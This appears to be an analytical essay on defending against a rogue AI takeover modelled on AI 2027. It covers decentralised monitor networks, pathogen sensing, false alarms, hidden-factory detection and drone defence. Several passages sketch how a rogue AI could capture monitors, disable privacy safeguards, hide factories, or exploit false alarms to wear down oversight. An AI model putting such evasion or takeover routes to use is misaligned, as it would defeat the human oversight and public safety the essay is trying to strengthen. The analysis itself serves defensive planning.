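A single authority could share data quickly and afford the best security staff, but a rogue that captured it would control everything. Suppose a national network has a 5% chance of being captured, while 50 local networks with fewer experts have a 20% chance each. If the local networks fail independently, the rogue would capture about ten on average and have almost no chance of capturing all 50. But if they all buy the same AI and share its flaws, the chance of losing all 50 could be 20%, compared with 5% for the national network.

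The harm from ten captured networks would depend on what they do. If they were police forces, the other 40 could still resist. If they were pathogen sensors, an outbreak could spread unnoticed through ten cities, though sensors elsewhere might detect it when it reached them. Local control therefore seems better suited to preventing a seizure of power than to preventing every gap in defenses.

Peterson and colleagues compare three ways of organising surveillance. In the first, an authority watches everyone, which they think tends to lead to abuse. In the second, everyone can also watch the authority, which would limit abuse but destroy privacy. They prefer the third, a decentralised network of automatic monitors that shows people information only when it detects something on a list agreed in advance.

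Thinthread, an early experiment at America's National Security Agency, encrypted data about individuals unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. A rogue AI could also switch off privacy rules of this kind if it took control of the software that enforces them.

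In the network that Peterson and colleagues propose, the monitors would also watch each other and act at once against any that malfunctioned. A rogue AI would then have to capture many monitors before the rest noticed. But if it succeeded, it could use the same rule to declare the uncaptured monitors faulty and remove them. Peterson and colleagues want the design to be open, so that rival countries could trust it, and want every country to switch the system on at the same time. They admit they have no simple answer to what happens if one country is ready first and decides to attack.

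## Pathogen sensors, clean air and the course of an engineered epidemic

Health agencies have tested sewage for diseases such as polio for decades, so part of the sensor network that defenders would need already exists. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with a dozen pathogens before anybody raises the alarm. To prevent that, defenders would have to detect unknown organisms, recognise that they were dangerous, and slow their spread while they were still rare.

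### From sewage to an alarm

Infected people often shed a virus in their faeces, so one sample from a treatment plant can hold traces from hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor. Workers typically collect sewage over 24 hours, and a laboratory extracts the genetic material. Most programmes then use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure.

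*Metagenomics*, by the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, compares PCR to searching a document for a particular word. PCR is quick, cheap and sensitive, but somebody has to choose the target sequence in advance, and the test will miss any pathogen that does not contain it.

Sewage tests can miss even a natural variant of a virus. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. A widely used sewage test detected one before anyone reported it but missed the other. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), the missed type caused about 5–10% of American measles cases in 2025. Officials have since released a modified test, but they could do that only because they knew what the original had missed.

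Metagenomic sequencing does not require such a list. The laboratory reads up to billions of short fragments from the sample, and software compares them with databases of known organisms. An unknown pathogen could still be detected. Part of its genome might resemble that of a known virus, or a fragment might join sequences that do not occur together in nature, which would suggest engineering. Analysts can also look for any sequence that becomes steadily more common from week to week, even if they cannot identify it.

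Software flags a small share of the fragments for people to check. SecureBio (2026) found that even these threatened to overwhelm its reviewers. It now gives flagged fragments to leading AI models, which settle the clear cases and have cut the human workload by about 80%. But the same models could dismiss a real warning, so defenders would need good reason to trust them.

A compromise called hybrid capture uses molecular probes to pull out the genetic material of many viruses on a set list before sequencing. It detects those viruses at much lower levels but may make others harder to find. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues report in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) that most American programmes look for expected diseases, usually with PCR, and that only a small subset could detect a new one. They also warn that untargeted sequencing can pick up human DNA and reveal which diseases are common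 in a neighbourhood. This intrudes on privacy, though much less than the cameras and microphones in Bostrom's freedom tags.

Samples from air travellers and aircraft can sometimes be more useful than city sewage. Travellers can carry a new disease across the world in a day. The CDC (2026), America's public health agency, says more than a million arriving air passengers have volunteered for its sampling programme. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that detection can depend less on who provides a sample than on how much other microbes obscure the viruses in it. In SecureBio's early results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft waste than in city sewage.

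Air sampling also works, but its results are more informative for some viruses than for others. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* that 98.3% of air samples contained SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, so a positive result by itself carried almost no information. Influenza appeared in only 17.2% of samples, and its rises and falls closely followed national clinical data.

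### Sensitivity, delay and cost

Sequencing finds a virus only if the laboratory reads some of its genetic fragments, which can be extremely rare. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared sewage data from several studies with local infection rates. If 1% of a population caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, a laboratory reading a billion fragments would expect about 240 to come from the virus by the estimate from the most sensitive study, and less than one by the estimate from the least sensitive. Differences between sewers and between laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap.

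The cost varies just as widely. Grimm and colleagues estimate that detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at one site before it had infected 1% of people would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year. Detecting it before it had infected 0.01% would cost from $2 million to more than $1 billion. Capture probes reduce the cost at 0.01% to between $69,000 and $287,000, but only for viruses that the probes match. Viruses that spread through faeces, such as norovirus, are usually much cheaper to detect.

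Deep sequencing has sometimes detected a virus when very few people were infected. Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026), in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, describe CASPER, a network of 27 sites in nine states that covers 13 million people. SecureBio, a member of the network, says it once detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. It had found measles 21 times by March 2026. It acknowledges that these detections do not establish how sensitive the network is, because nobody has counted the cases the network missed.

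The results also arrive slowly. In August 2026, SecureBio said the network took fourteen days from collecting a sample to having a usable result, though its record was seven. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut this to three days within a year, mostly through better transport, automation and faster computing. The American government has proposed a system called Biothreat Radar that would take 24 hours.

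A national system need not be very expensive. Adalja and colleagues cite a Houston programme that spends as little as $500 per sample. At that price, two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million for 1,000 sites. Grimm proposes in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that the United States invest up to $100 million. But cheap tests may not be very sensitive to unknown viruses, especially if the laboratory saves money by using capture probes.

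American funding for sewage monitoring is falling. From 2020 to 2025, about $360 million a year paid for some 1,500 sites covering about 45% of the population, as well as airport programmes and research. Adalja and colleagues put the figure for 2026 at $155 million and the government's request for 2027 at $70 million. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* reports that most state sewage programmes rely entirely on federal money. Denmark also monitors its sewage, and Statens Serum Institut's *Wastewater-based surveillance of infectious diseases in Denmark* (2026) lists quick results among the advantages and lower sensitivity among the drawbacks.

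### BioWatch and the cost of false alarms

BioWatch shows that a sensor network can run for years without people coming to rely on it. The American government has used it since 2003 to test city air for a short list of germs that terrorists might release. Workers collect filters from rooftops, subways and airports and take them to laboratories, and the whole process can take up to 36 hours. WUSF (2015) reports that the programme cost $87 million in a year and produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, or about one a month.

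According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015), false alarms threatened to disrupt a Super Bowl and a Democratic National Convention. Officials decided to ignore them, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Most of the alarms were for tularemia (rabbit fever), and harmless relatives of the germ seem to have caused them.

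The officials were right to ignore these alarms, but the habit could lead them to ignore a real attack. If a real attack came once every 20 years and false alarms came every month, only about one alarm in 240 would be real, and an official who closed a city each time would soon lose their job.

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, found no reliable evidence of what BioWatch could detect. Officials said it would catch an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had not worked out how well the equipment had to perform to do so. They could not release live germs in a city, so they relied on test chambers and imitation germs. The government cancelled a replacement meant to give results in under six hours. GAO advised against further upgrades until it was known what the existing system could do, and later concluded that officials had not fully followed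 this advice.

Metagenomic sequencing reads much more of a germ's genome, so it should be better at telling dangerous germs from harmless relatives, but it also finds many more anomalies. In 2025, a contractor found what looked like partly synthetic SARS-CoV-2 in American sewage and could not rule out malice. The report reached health officials just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and lacked the context they needed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) says that experts took several days to trace the finding to laboratory contamination.

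Other signals were real but harmless. In 2024, traces of H5 bird flu in sewage led to costly investigations before officials found that they came from milk processing and the washing of farm vehicles. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) describe how their company, Biobot, monitored sewage at 14 sites during the football World Cup. It identified 983 viral species and found rubella at one site. The amount of rubella stayed flat instead of rising and falling as it would in an outbreak, and its genetic sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The most likely source was a nearby research facility, but Biobot had no validated PCR test for rubella in sewage to confirm this.

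Officials could handle alarms better if they agreed beforehand who checks them, which independent test confirms them, and who may act on them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points to PulseNet, an American network that sequences germs found in food. PulseNet introduced sequencing together with standard methods and training for local staff, and it prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year. Many newer programmes lack such links to local staff. Adalja and colleagues found, for example, that airport results do not always reach the nearest city.

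### What each day of delay costs

Suppose an engineered virus is spreading in a city of a million people, and the number who have caught it doubles every three days. Health officials notice the outbreak when that number reaches 1,000 (0.1% of residents), and they take a week to respond. In that week the number doubles about 2.3 times, to roughly 5,000 (0.5%).

This assumes that officials know about the virus as soon as it reaches 0.1%. If workers collect the sample at that level, the outbreak grows further before the laboratory has a result.

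| Time from sample to result | Total delay, with a week to respond | Share of the city infected when the response begins |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 7 days | 0.5% |
| 3 days (SecureBio's target) | 10 days | 1% |
| 7 days (CASPER's record) | 14 days | 2.5% |
| 14 days (SecureBio's starting point) | 21 days | About 13% |

The last figure is slightly too high, since growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect. Cutting the laboratory's time from 14 days to 3 would save 11 days. Making the sensor ten times as sensitive would save about 10 days, because infections that double every 3 days take that long to grow tenfold.

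Making detection more sensitive would probably cost more than making it faster. Based on the two more sensitive of the three American studies Grimm and colleagues used, detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.1% would require sequencing roughly 4 to 17 billion fragments a week at each site. SecureBio hopes to reach about 80 billion a week across its programme, enough for 5 to 19 sites at that standard.

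The response may also take longer than a week. Researchers in Oregon tested stored sewage after a 30-case measles outbreak and found the virus in samples from about ten weeks before the first reported cases, but nobody had tested them for measles at the time. Once doctors had confirmed a case, officials needed 15 weeks to end the outbreak, even though measles has an effective vaccine. Colorado did better, with sewage testing positive about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Officials then traced 225 contacts and found five more cases.

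Early detection in one city would not help much if the virus had started somewhere without sensors. CASPER covers about 4% of Americans and less than 0.2% of the world's population. Sampling travellers narrows this gap, but only works once infected people start travelling.

### Testing Buterin's figures against measles

Sensors only detect an outbreak, so other measures have to slow it. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to quarantine by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune defences of the nose, throat and lungs by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He puts the total at "perhaps 10-20x" and says it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

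Measles has a reproduction number (R) of about 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, so Buterin's claim holds except at the very top of the range, where the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. Dividing by his lower figure of 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles spreads.

That would still be a big improvement. In the simplest standard model of an epidemic, a disease with an R of 12 infects nearly everyone. At 1.2 it infects about 31% of people before it dies out, and at 1.8 about 73%. A lower R also slows the spread, which leaves more time to develop a vaccine. Few known airborne diseases are as infectious as measles. For one with an R of 3, roughly that of the original COVID-19 virus, a tenfold reduction would be more than enough to stop an epidemic. However, an engineered virus might be as infectious as measles or worse.

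The harder problem is coverage. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor *f* but reaches only a share *c* of it, the transmission that remains is

(1 − *c*) + *c*/*f*.

Suppose filters and lamps cut transmission fourfold in offices and schools, but half of all infections happen in homes, which have neither. Total transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5% of its original level, which is a 1.6-fold reduction overall. Buterin's three measures lose most of their combined effect in the same way.

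| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Combined reduction | R for measles | R for a virus that starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.67–1.0 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.1–1.6 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 1.6–2.5 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 4.2–6.3 | 1.04 |

A virus like the original COVID-19 would therefore stop spreading at 80% coverage but could just about continue at 50%. Measles would keep spreading even at 90%.

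The table's combined reduction is optimistic because it assumes that each measure's gaps fall in different places. The gaps would probably overlap, since a crowded home without an air filter may also lack rapid tests. If the same 10% of transmission escaped all three measures, the combined reduction would be 6.7-fold instead of 11-fold. Even perfect protection against the other 90% could not raise it above 10-fold. If the unprotected people mostly met each other, the disease could spread among them almost as fast as if nobody had any protection.

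### Evidence on air treatment, early warning and vaccines

Buterin offers his three factors as illustrations, not measurements. A factor of 4 for air means preventing 75% of transmission, and the evidence that air treatment can do this outside a laboratory is mixed.

The equipment works well. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter removes at least 99.97% of very small test particles from the air that passes through it. Far-UVC lamps use a short wavelength of ultraviolet light that kills microbes but hardly penetrates skin. In a room-sized test chamber in 2022, they reduced live bacteria in the air by more than 98%. But people in a real building can infect each other at close range before the air between them reaches a filter or the light has time to work, and they also spend time in untreated rooms.

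Results from occupied buildings vary much more. During the COVID-19 pandemic, classrooms with strong mechanical ventilation in Italy's Marche region had roughly 80% fewer infections than classrooms that relied on windows. That is slightly better than Buterin's 75%, though the schools may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial published in 2025 tested ordinary germicidal ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9% lower with the units on, a difference that could have been due to chance, and a secondary analysis put the reduction at 12%. Both figures are far below 75%, but the trial does not refute Buterin because it did not test far-UVC lamps throughout a whole town.

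A big advantage of air treatment over measures that wait for an alarm is that it works from the first infection. If each infected person infects three others after five days, the outbreak doubles roughly every three days, and infections multiply about a hundredfold over the 21 days in the last row of the delay table. If air treatment reduced transmission by a factor of only 1.6, they would multiply about 14-fold, so even modest filters would make a slow sensor much more useful.

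Buterin's factor of 3 for early notice depends on how soon people become infectious. Suppose they cause 40% of their infections before any test could show they were infected, and isolation prevents 90% of the rest. They would still cause 46% as many infections as they would without early notice, so the factor would be about 2.2. The test would also have to detect the new disease. PCR works very well for testing many people once laboratories know what to look for, and SecureBio is discussing ways to develop a validated PCR test for a new threat more quickly. Until that test existed, people would need personal devices that could detect unknown viruses, and Buterin assumes very advanced technology of this kind.

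Vaccines take longer still. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took much longer, and no regulator approved a fully tested vaccine until that December. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. An outbreak that doubled every three days could double 33 times in that period, enough in theory to spread from one person to everyone on Earth. A vaccine would therefore arrive too late unless other measures had already slowed the virus. AI might shorten the design and some of the testing, but design took only days even in 2020.

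### Many releases, silent infections and mirror life

Buterin thinks widespread sequencing would catch even a combination of pathogens and chemicals that are dangerous only together. Releasing more pathogens gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. If each of the dozen in *AI 2027* has a 50% chance of escaping early detection, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 escape is about one in 4,000, and so is the chance that defenders catch all 12. Defenders would almost certainly know early on that they were under attack, but would almost certainly have missed at least one of the pathogens.

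If all the pathogens shared a feature that the sensors were bad at detecting, the chance of missing every one could be 50%. Separate outbreaks would also need the same laboratories and experts, and there would be no unaffected region to send help. Clean air would matter more then, because a filter works on every airborne pathogen, whether or not anyone has identified it.

Sensors could help most against a slow, silent infection, since doctors would have no sick patients to alert them. Defenders would also have more time to respond. If an infection doubled every 30 days, a three-week delay would take it from 0.1% of people to only 0.16%. But not all infections show up well in sewage. Grimm and colleagues found no trace of some long-lasting viruses in several of their studies, although many people carry them. SecureBio is therefore also looking into monitoring donated blood.

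Officials might still ignore a silent infection after finding it. It would look like one more harmless virus among the hundreds that sequencing detects, and few governments would close schools over a virus that had made nobody ill. They would be more likely to act if analysts could show that somebody had engineered it.

Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules and could defeat several of these defences. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and urged researchers not to create them.

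Standard sequencing might not read a mirror organism's genetic code, so defenders would probably need different sensors. Vaccines might not work well, because they rely on the immune system recognising the pathogen. Filters should still trap mirror bacteria, and ultraviolet light should still damage them. But if the bacteria grew in soil and water, people could catch them from the environment rather than from each other, and lowering R would not prevent that. Buterin says his argument about disease does not cover mirror life, though he doubts that it could give an AI a sudden, complete victory. He also thinks it is easier to see how people would defend themselves. That may be true for people in sealed buildings, but it is less convincing for crops and forests.

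### An alarm when there is no treatment

An early alarm can save lives even when there is no vaccine or proven drug. In 2003, governments had neither for SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, but they stopped the outbreak after about 8,000 known cases by finding infected people, isolating them and tracing their contacts. This worked largely because people with SARS were most infectious after they had become visibly ill. If a disease spread before symptoms appeared, governments would have to find infected people by testing.

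The final number of infections also depends on how far R falls. If 0.5% of a city is infectious when the response begins and R drops to 0.9, the disease will eventually infect about another 4.5% of the city. If R drops to 0.5, it will infect only about another 0.5%. With an alarm, healthy people also know when to wear respirators or stay at home, and places the disease has not reached can close their borders.

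Suppose sensors exposed the silent pathogens in *AI 2027* when 0.5% of the world's population was infected, and Consensus-1 responded by triggering them immediately. About 40 million people could die instead of about eight billion. The survivors would have met the lowest standard of containment but would still face an AI that controlled the factories and had drones to send after them.

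## Drones and other monitoring of the physical world

In *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 can hunt down the survivors because it already has factories across much of the world. Defenders who found such factories early might keep a rogue AI from building an army. But in the story, the factories spread from special economic zones that both governments approved, so a monitoring fleet could have photographed them for two years without finding anything illegal. Monitoring would be more useful against an AI that had to build in secret or lied to officials about what its factories made.

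### Signs of a hidden factory

A factory needs electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose a hidden robot factory draws 10 megawatts, about as much as 8,000 American homes. If it buys power from the grid, the power company has a record. If it runs on solar panels in a country as cloudy as Germany, it needs roughly a square kilometre of them, which would be obvious in satellite pictures. If it runs on diesel generators, it needs about two tanker lorries of fuel a day.

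Heavy products also have to leave the site. The zones in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month. If each robot weighed 60 kg, the finished robots would fill about 100 large lorries a day, and other lorries would have to bring in the metal, motors and batteries.

| Sign | How defenders could notice it | Why it proves little by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Thermal cameras on satellites and aircraft | Foundries, bakeries and greenhouses are warm too |
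| Electricity use | Power companies' meters | Many lawful businesses use as much |
| Traffic | Road cameras and aerial cameras | Any busy warehouse attracts lorries |
| Purchases | Records kept by suppliers, banks and customs officers | Ordinary manufacturers buy the same parts |
| Radio signals | Receivers on masts or aircraft | Towns are full of phones and wireless machinery |

These signs are more informative in combination. A furniture warehouse that uses as much power as a steelworks is worth inspecting, even if its rent and taxes are in order. Such mismatches could expose a rogue AI that hides behind human allies, as in Karnofsky's story.

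Defenders would have a much better chance of finding a factory for humanoid robots or armoured vehicles than one for small drones, because making smaller products leaves fainter signs. Ten thousand drones weighing a kilogram each would fit in one lorry, and their makers might need no more power than an ordinary workshop.

### Aircraft needed to watch a whole country

The American Air Force mounts a set of cameras called Gorgon Stare on its large Reaper drones. FlightGlobal reports that one drone with the second version can monitor everything that moves over 100 square kilometres for several hours. Germany covers about 357,000 square kilometres, so monitoring all of it would take about 3,570 of these drones in the air at all times.

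It would also need replacements for those on the ground. If a country has area *A*, each aircraft watches area *a* for *h* hours a day, and a share *m* of the fleet is under repair, the number of aircraft it needs is

(*A*/*a*) × (24/*h*) × 1/(1 − *m*).

Suppose a working aircraft spends eight hours a day over its area and the rest of the day refuelling, travelling or having routine checks. Three aircraft could then take turns to cover each area around the clock. If a quarter of the fleet is under repair, each area would need four aircraft, and Germany would need about 14,300.

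Systems that cover less ground would need far larger fleets. The first version of Gorgon Stare covered a square four kilometres across, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Navy SBIR, an American programme that funds research by small companies, describes a system called Redkite that covers 12 square kilometres.

| Camera system | Area each aircraft watches | Aircraft in the air | Whole fleet |
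|---|---|---|---|
| Gorgon Stare, second version | 100 km² | 3,570 | About 14,300 |
| Gorgon Stare, first version | 16 km² | About 22,300 | About 89,000 |
| Redkite | 12 km² | 29,750 | 119,000 |

The US Air Force has bought only a few hundred Reapers. At $30 million each, 14,300 of them would cost about $430 billion, several times Germany's annual defence budget. A fleet that size would also record where everyone went, which the judges in the Baltimore case objected to.

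But finding a factory doesn't require continuous coverage, because a factory takes months to build and stays where it is. If an aircraft spent five minutes over each 100-square-kilometre block and two minutes flying to the next, 18 aircraft in the air could photograph all of Germany every day. With the same allowance for refuelling and repairs, the whole fleet would be about 70 aircraft. Defenders would need thousands only to follow moving people or vehicles.

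Satellites can cover much more ground but cannot hover. Maxar, a satellite company, says in *A tale of two GEOINT missions* that it produced an average of 1.5 million square kilometres of new images a day when it had five satellites. At that rate, they would take about 100 days to photograph all the land on Earth once, and they pass over any one country only briefly. This would probably be enough to notice a large new factory, but not to see what its lorries carried.

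Fixed sensors are cheaper still, since most buildings already have an electricity meter. Defenders could use meters, customs records and satellite pictures to choose suspicious places, then send a drone to look. Police in Chula Vista, California, have done something similar since 2018, sending drones to emergency calls so that officers can see the scene before they arrive. Many other American police forces have started similar programmes, but these drones depend on somebody reporting a problem first.

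A national version would need far fewer aircraft than continuous coverage. A drone flying at 60 km/h can reach anything within ten kilometres in ten minutes, so about 1,400 launch stations could cover Germany, allowing for overlap between their ranges. Small police drones also cost a tiny fraction of what a Reaper does.

### Who would look at the pictures

*A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas* explains that a picture sharp enough to track people needs more than 44 million pixels per square kilometre. At that sharpness, a single picture of Germany would contain about 16 trillion pixels.

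People could still look through one such picture a day. At ten seconds per square kilometre, the work would take about 990 hours, or roughly 125 people on eight-hour shifts. But checking every square kilometre once a minute would require about 60,000 people on duty at all times, so continuous monitoring would depend on AI. Sierra Nevada Corporation's *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features* advertises the system as compatible with AI that detects, classifies and tracks objects.

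Defenders looking for factories could manage the false alarms. Suppose a country has 200,000 industrial buildings and the defenders' AI wrongly flags 1% of them. A hundred inspectors, each visiting one building a day, could check all 2,000 in 20 working days. A factory, unlike a drone, would still be there when they arrived. The inspectors could not keep up, however, if the AI flagged a different 2,000 buildings every day.

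Missed factories would be harder to deal with, particularly if a rogue had captured the AI that reads the pictures. Defenders could send people to a random sample of the buildings that the AI had classified as ordinary. These visits would probably not find a single hidden factory among 200,000 buildings, but they could show whether the AI was regularly missing things.

### Ukraine's network of microphones

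Ukraine has shown that a country can monitor its low airspace cheaply. Since 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine with thousands of Shahed drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and fly low enough that radar can miss them. Ukraine listens for them with networks of microphones called Zvook and Sky Fortress.

Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá. Zvook hledá jejich zvukovou stopu pomocí mikrofonů* explains how Zvook, a Ukrainian system, detects drones by sound. Engineers put microphones on phone masts, roofs and hills, each with a small computer. They trained the software on hundreds of thousands of recordings to tell a drone's engine from traffic, wind, barking dogs and farm machinery. When several microphones pick up the same engine at slightly different times, the system calculates the drone's direction, speed and approximate height. It sends these to the tablets of mobile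 crews who shoot drones down.

The NATO official Tom Goffus says in Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system* that Ukraine's acoustic sensors cover the whole country below 1,000 metres for less than €50 million, roughly the price of two Reaper drones. The American general James Hecker put the number of sensors in the network, called Sky Fortress, at 9,500 in July 2024, according to Aviation Week's *Ukraine Achieving Low-Cost Kills Against Russia's Attack Drones*. SOFX, a military news site, says each sensor costs $400 to $500 and reports that Ukrainian crews destroyed 80 of 84 drones in one attack.

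That is a 95% success rate, but it comes from a single attack and depended on the gunners as well as the microphones. Russia has also changed its drones since then. UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* lists the targets that Ukraine says it intercepted in September 2026, including 2,722 ordinary Shaheds and 1,935 jet-powered ones. The list leaves out the drones that got through, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

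Faster drones are a particular problem for microphones because sound takes about 15 seconds to travel five kilometres. In that time an ordinary Shahed, at about 180 km/h, moves roughly 700 metres, while a jet drone at 400 km/h moves about 1.6 km. The crews also have less than half as long to get ready.

Other countries still consider Ukraine's acoustic sensor network worth copying. Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026) reports a pilot network in Lithuania, and United24 Media says NATO has agreed to help pay for 15,000 newer sensors in Ukraine. NATO's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) urges members to test such networks often, with live fire as well as simulations.

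Microphones, like PCR tests, work best at detecting things their makers expected. Ukraine's engineers had plenty of recordings of Shaheds, which have loud engines. A rogue AI's drones might have quiet electric motors, and nobody would have recorded them before the first attack.

### Drones hidden in lorries

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that its agents had hidden in lorries and driven close to the runways. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. OKDiario's *Engineers built a cheap weapon that detects drones by sound alone* says that Ukraine used 117 drones, and that American officials estimated the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Ukraine's claim of $7 billion in damage is disputed.

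Sensors along Russia's border could not have helped, because the drones took off well inside the country. Aerial cameras would have shown only lorries on ordinary roads. The attack also did not need a large factory, so a search for unusual heat or power use would probably have found nothing.

Continuous footage might have helped Russian investigators after the attack. Analysts can rewind Gorgon Stare's recordings, and with a similar system the investigators could have followed the lorries back to wherever agents had loaded them. Against a rogue AI, the same method might lead defenders to a workshop before it supplied a second attack. A single picture a day would not show where a lorry came from, so this method requires the more expensive continuous coverage.

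It would have been simpler to keep the bombers under cover. Many stood in the open, where a drone with a small charge could reach them. Strong shelters would have given them some protection even if nobody had noticed the lorries. This supports Buterin's preference for armouring targets, although sheltering a whole power grid would be much harder.

### False alarms and a missed bomb at European airports

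In September 2025, reports of drones closed Copenhagen Airport for four hours, and airlines cancelled at least 109 flights. That November, drone reports disrupted Belgian airports ten times in eight days. In *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'*, Paternoster and Schumann (2025) looked at more than 24 airports in 12 countries and found that such disruptions had quadrupled since January 2024. An engineer they cite explains that many drones are too small and light for standard radar to detect.

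Many of the reports may have been mistaken. According to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025), the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reviewed about 60 sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025. Only four involved confirmed Russian drones. At least 14 had another explanation, such as an ordinary aircraft, a ship or a star, and there was no evidence to verify another 40.

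Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) report that after a nine-month investigation, Danish police could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones at Copenhagen Airport when it shut down. The Danish armed forces, however, concluded that drones had flown over military sites in the same month as the shutdown. French commandos searched a tanker that had passed Denmark and found no sign that drones had taken off from it (Fortune, 2025).

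Governments responded mainly by buying equipment. Belgium installed new detection systems, and the Netherlands planned to spend up to €2.5 billion on detection, jamming and weapons. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Germany accuses Russia of a drone bomb attempt at Leipzig* that Germany's eight biggest airports are also getting drone detection.

More sensors can also mean more reported drones. *Drony paraliżują europejskie lotnisko. 28 groźnych incydentów w pół roku* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that air traffic controllers recorded 28 drone sightings at Berlin's airport in the first half of 2026, seven of which stopped flights. Better detection may explain part of the increase in sightings there. *UK military sites see near-daily drone incidents in 2026* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that incidents at or near British military sites rose from 126 in 2024 to 250 in 2025 and about 340 in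 the first eight months of 2026. It is hard to know how much of that rise comes from people watching more carefully.

A real attack could still get past the sensors. On 4 August 2026, staff at Leipzig/Halle Airport found a drone carrying explosives among Ukrainian cargo planes. Fakti.bg's *On the verge of disaster* reports, citing German journalists, that the airport's cameras had apparently recorded the drone arriving at 7:28 pm. An employee noticed it at 11:42 pm. The airport's anti-drone system had missed it, and the German interior minister said its makers had probably designed it to get past such systems.

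The Irish Times' *How luck, not security, prevented disaster at Leipzig airport* (2026) credits a defective detonator and an alert bus driver with preventing disaster. A camera recorded the drone, but nobody recognised it in time. An AI watching the footage might have raised the alarm at 7:28, if it could tell small drones from birds well enough to avoid false alarms every few minutes.

Germany blamed Russia four weeks later. The Los Angeles Times article *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026) says investigators recognised the drone's parts, explosives and detonator from earlier Russian operations. They would have no earlier operations by a rogue AI to compare its weapons with. If the AI copied another country's designs, a government might even retaliate against that country by mistake.

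### The gap between seeing a drone and stopping it

Most of the equipment at European airports can detect a drone but not stop it. In Associated Press' *What to know as Germany investigates an explosive drone* (2026), the security consultant Eric Schouten explains that airports cannot simply jam a drone's signals, because jamming would also affect aircraft. Anyone shooting a drone down would have to consider where it and the bullets would land. In October 2025, Germany's government proposed letting police shoot drones down, but detection and response are still separate. The new system at Berlin's airport alerts the security services, who then decide what to do.

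Ukrainian crews can act much faster, partly because an unidentified drone flying towards a city during a Russian attack is probably hostile, whereas one over a peaceful country probably isn't. If European police had fired at everything in *Trouw*'s list, they would have fired at some ordinary aircraft. The Dutch drone expert Wiebe de Jager says in The Star's *Explainer-Drone incursions* (2025) that defenders must be "absolutely sure" something is hostile before they intervene.

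A rogue AI could exploit this caution without hurting anyone. Benia points out in *Europe is learning the wrong lesson from Russia's drone war* that an attacker who creates enough doubt to close an airport doesn't need to defeat its defences. Each closure costs money and keeps police busy, and after many false alarms officials may stop responding, as they did with BioWatch. She recommends organising defence as Ukraine does, by sharing information from many sensors and letting local teams act without waiting for orders.

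That advice fits Buterin's wish for local control of physical security. It would also make mistakes more likely in peacetime, because more people would be allowed to shoot. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance when the rules change. Once they knew a rogue AI was attacking, they could ground civilian aircraft and let local teams fire at anything still flying. This would help defenders stop more of the drones they detect, but it would come too late for the first strike.

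Getting equipment in place may take longer. A confidential report by the European Defence Agency, described in Antena 3's *Europa nu ține pasul cu războiul dronelor*, found that European Union countries spent six times as much on defences against drones and other short-range air threats in 2025 as in 2024. But only about a third of the programmes are likely to be ready by 2030. The agency also warned that drones are changing so quickly that equipment may be out of date before anyone can use it.

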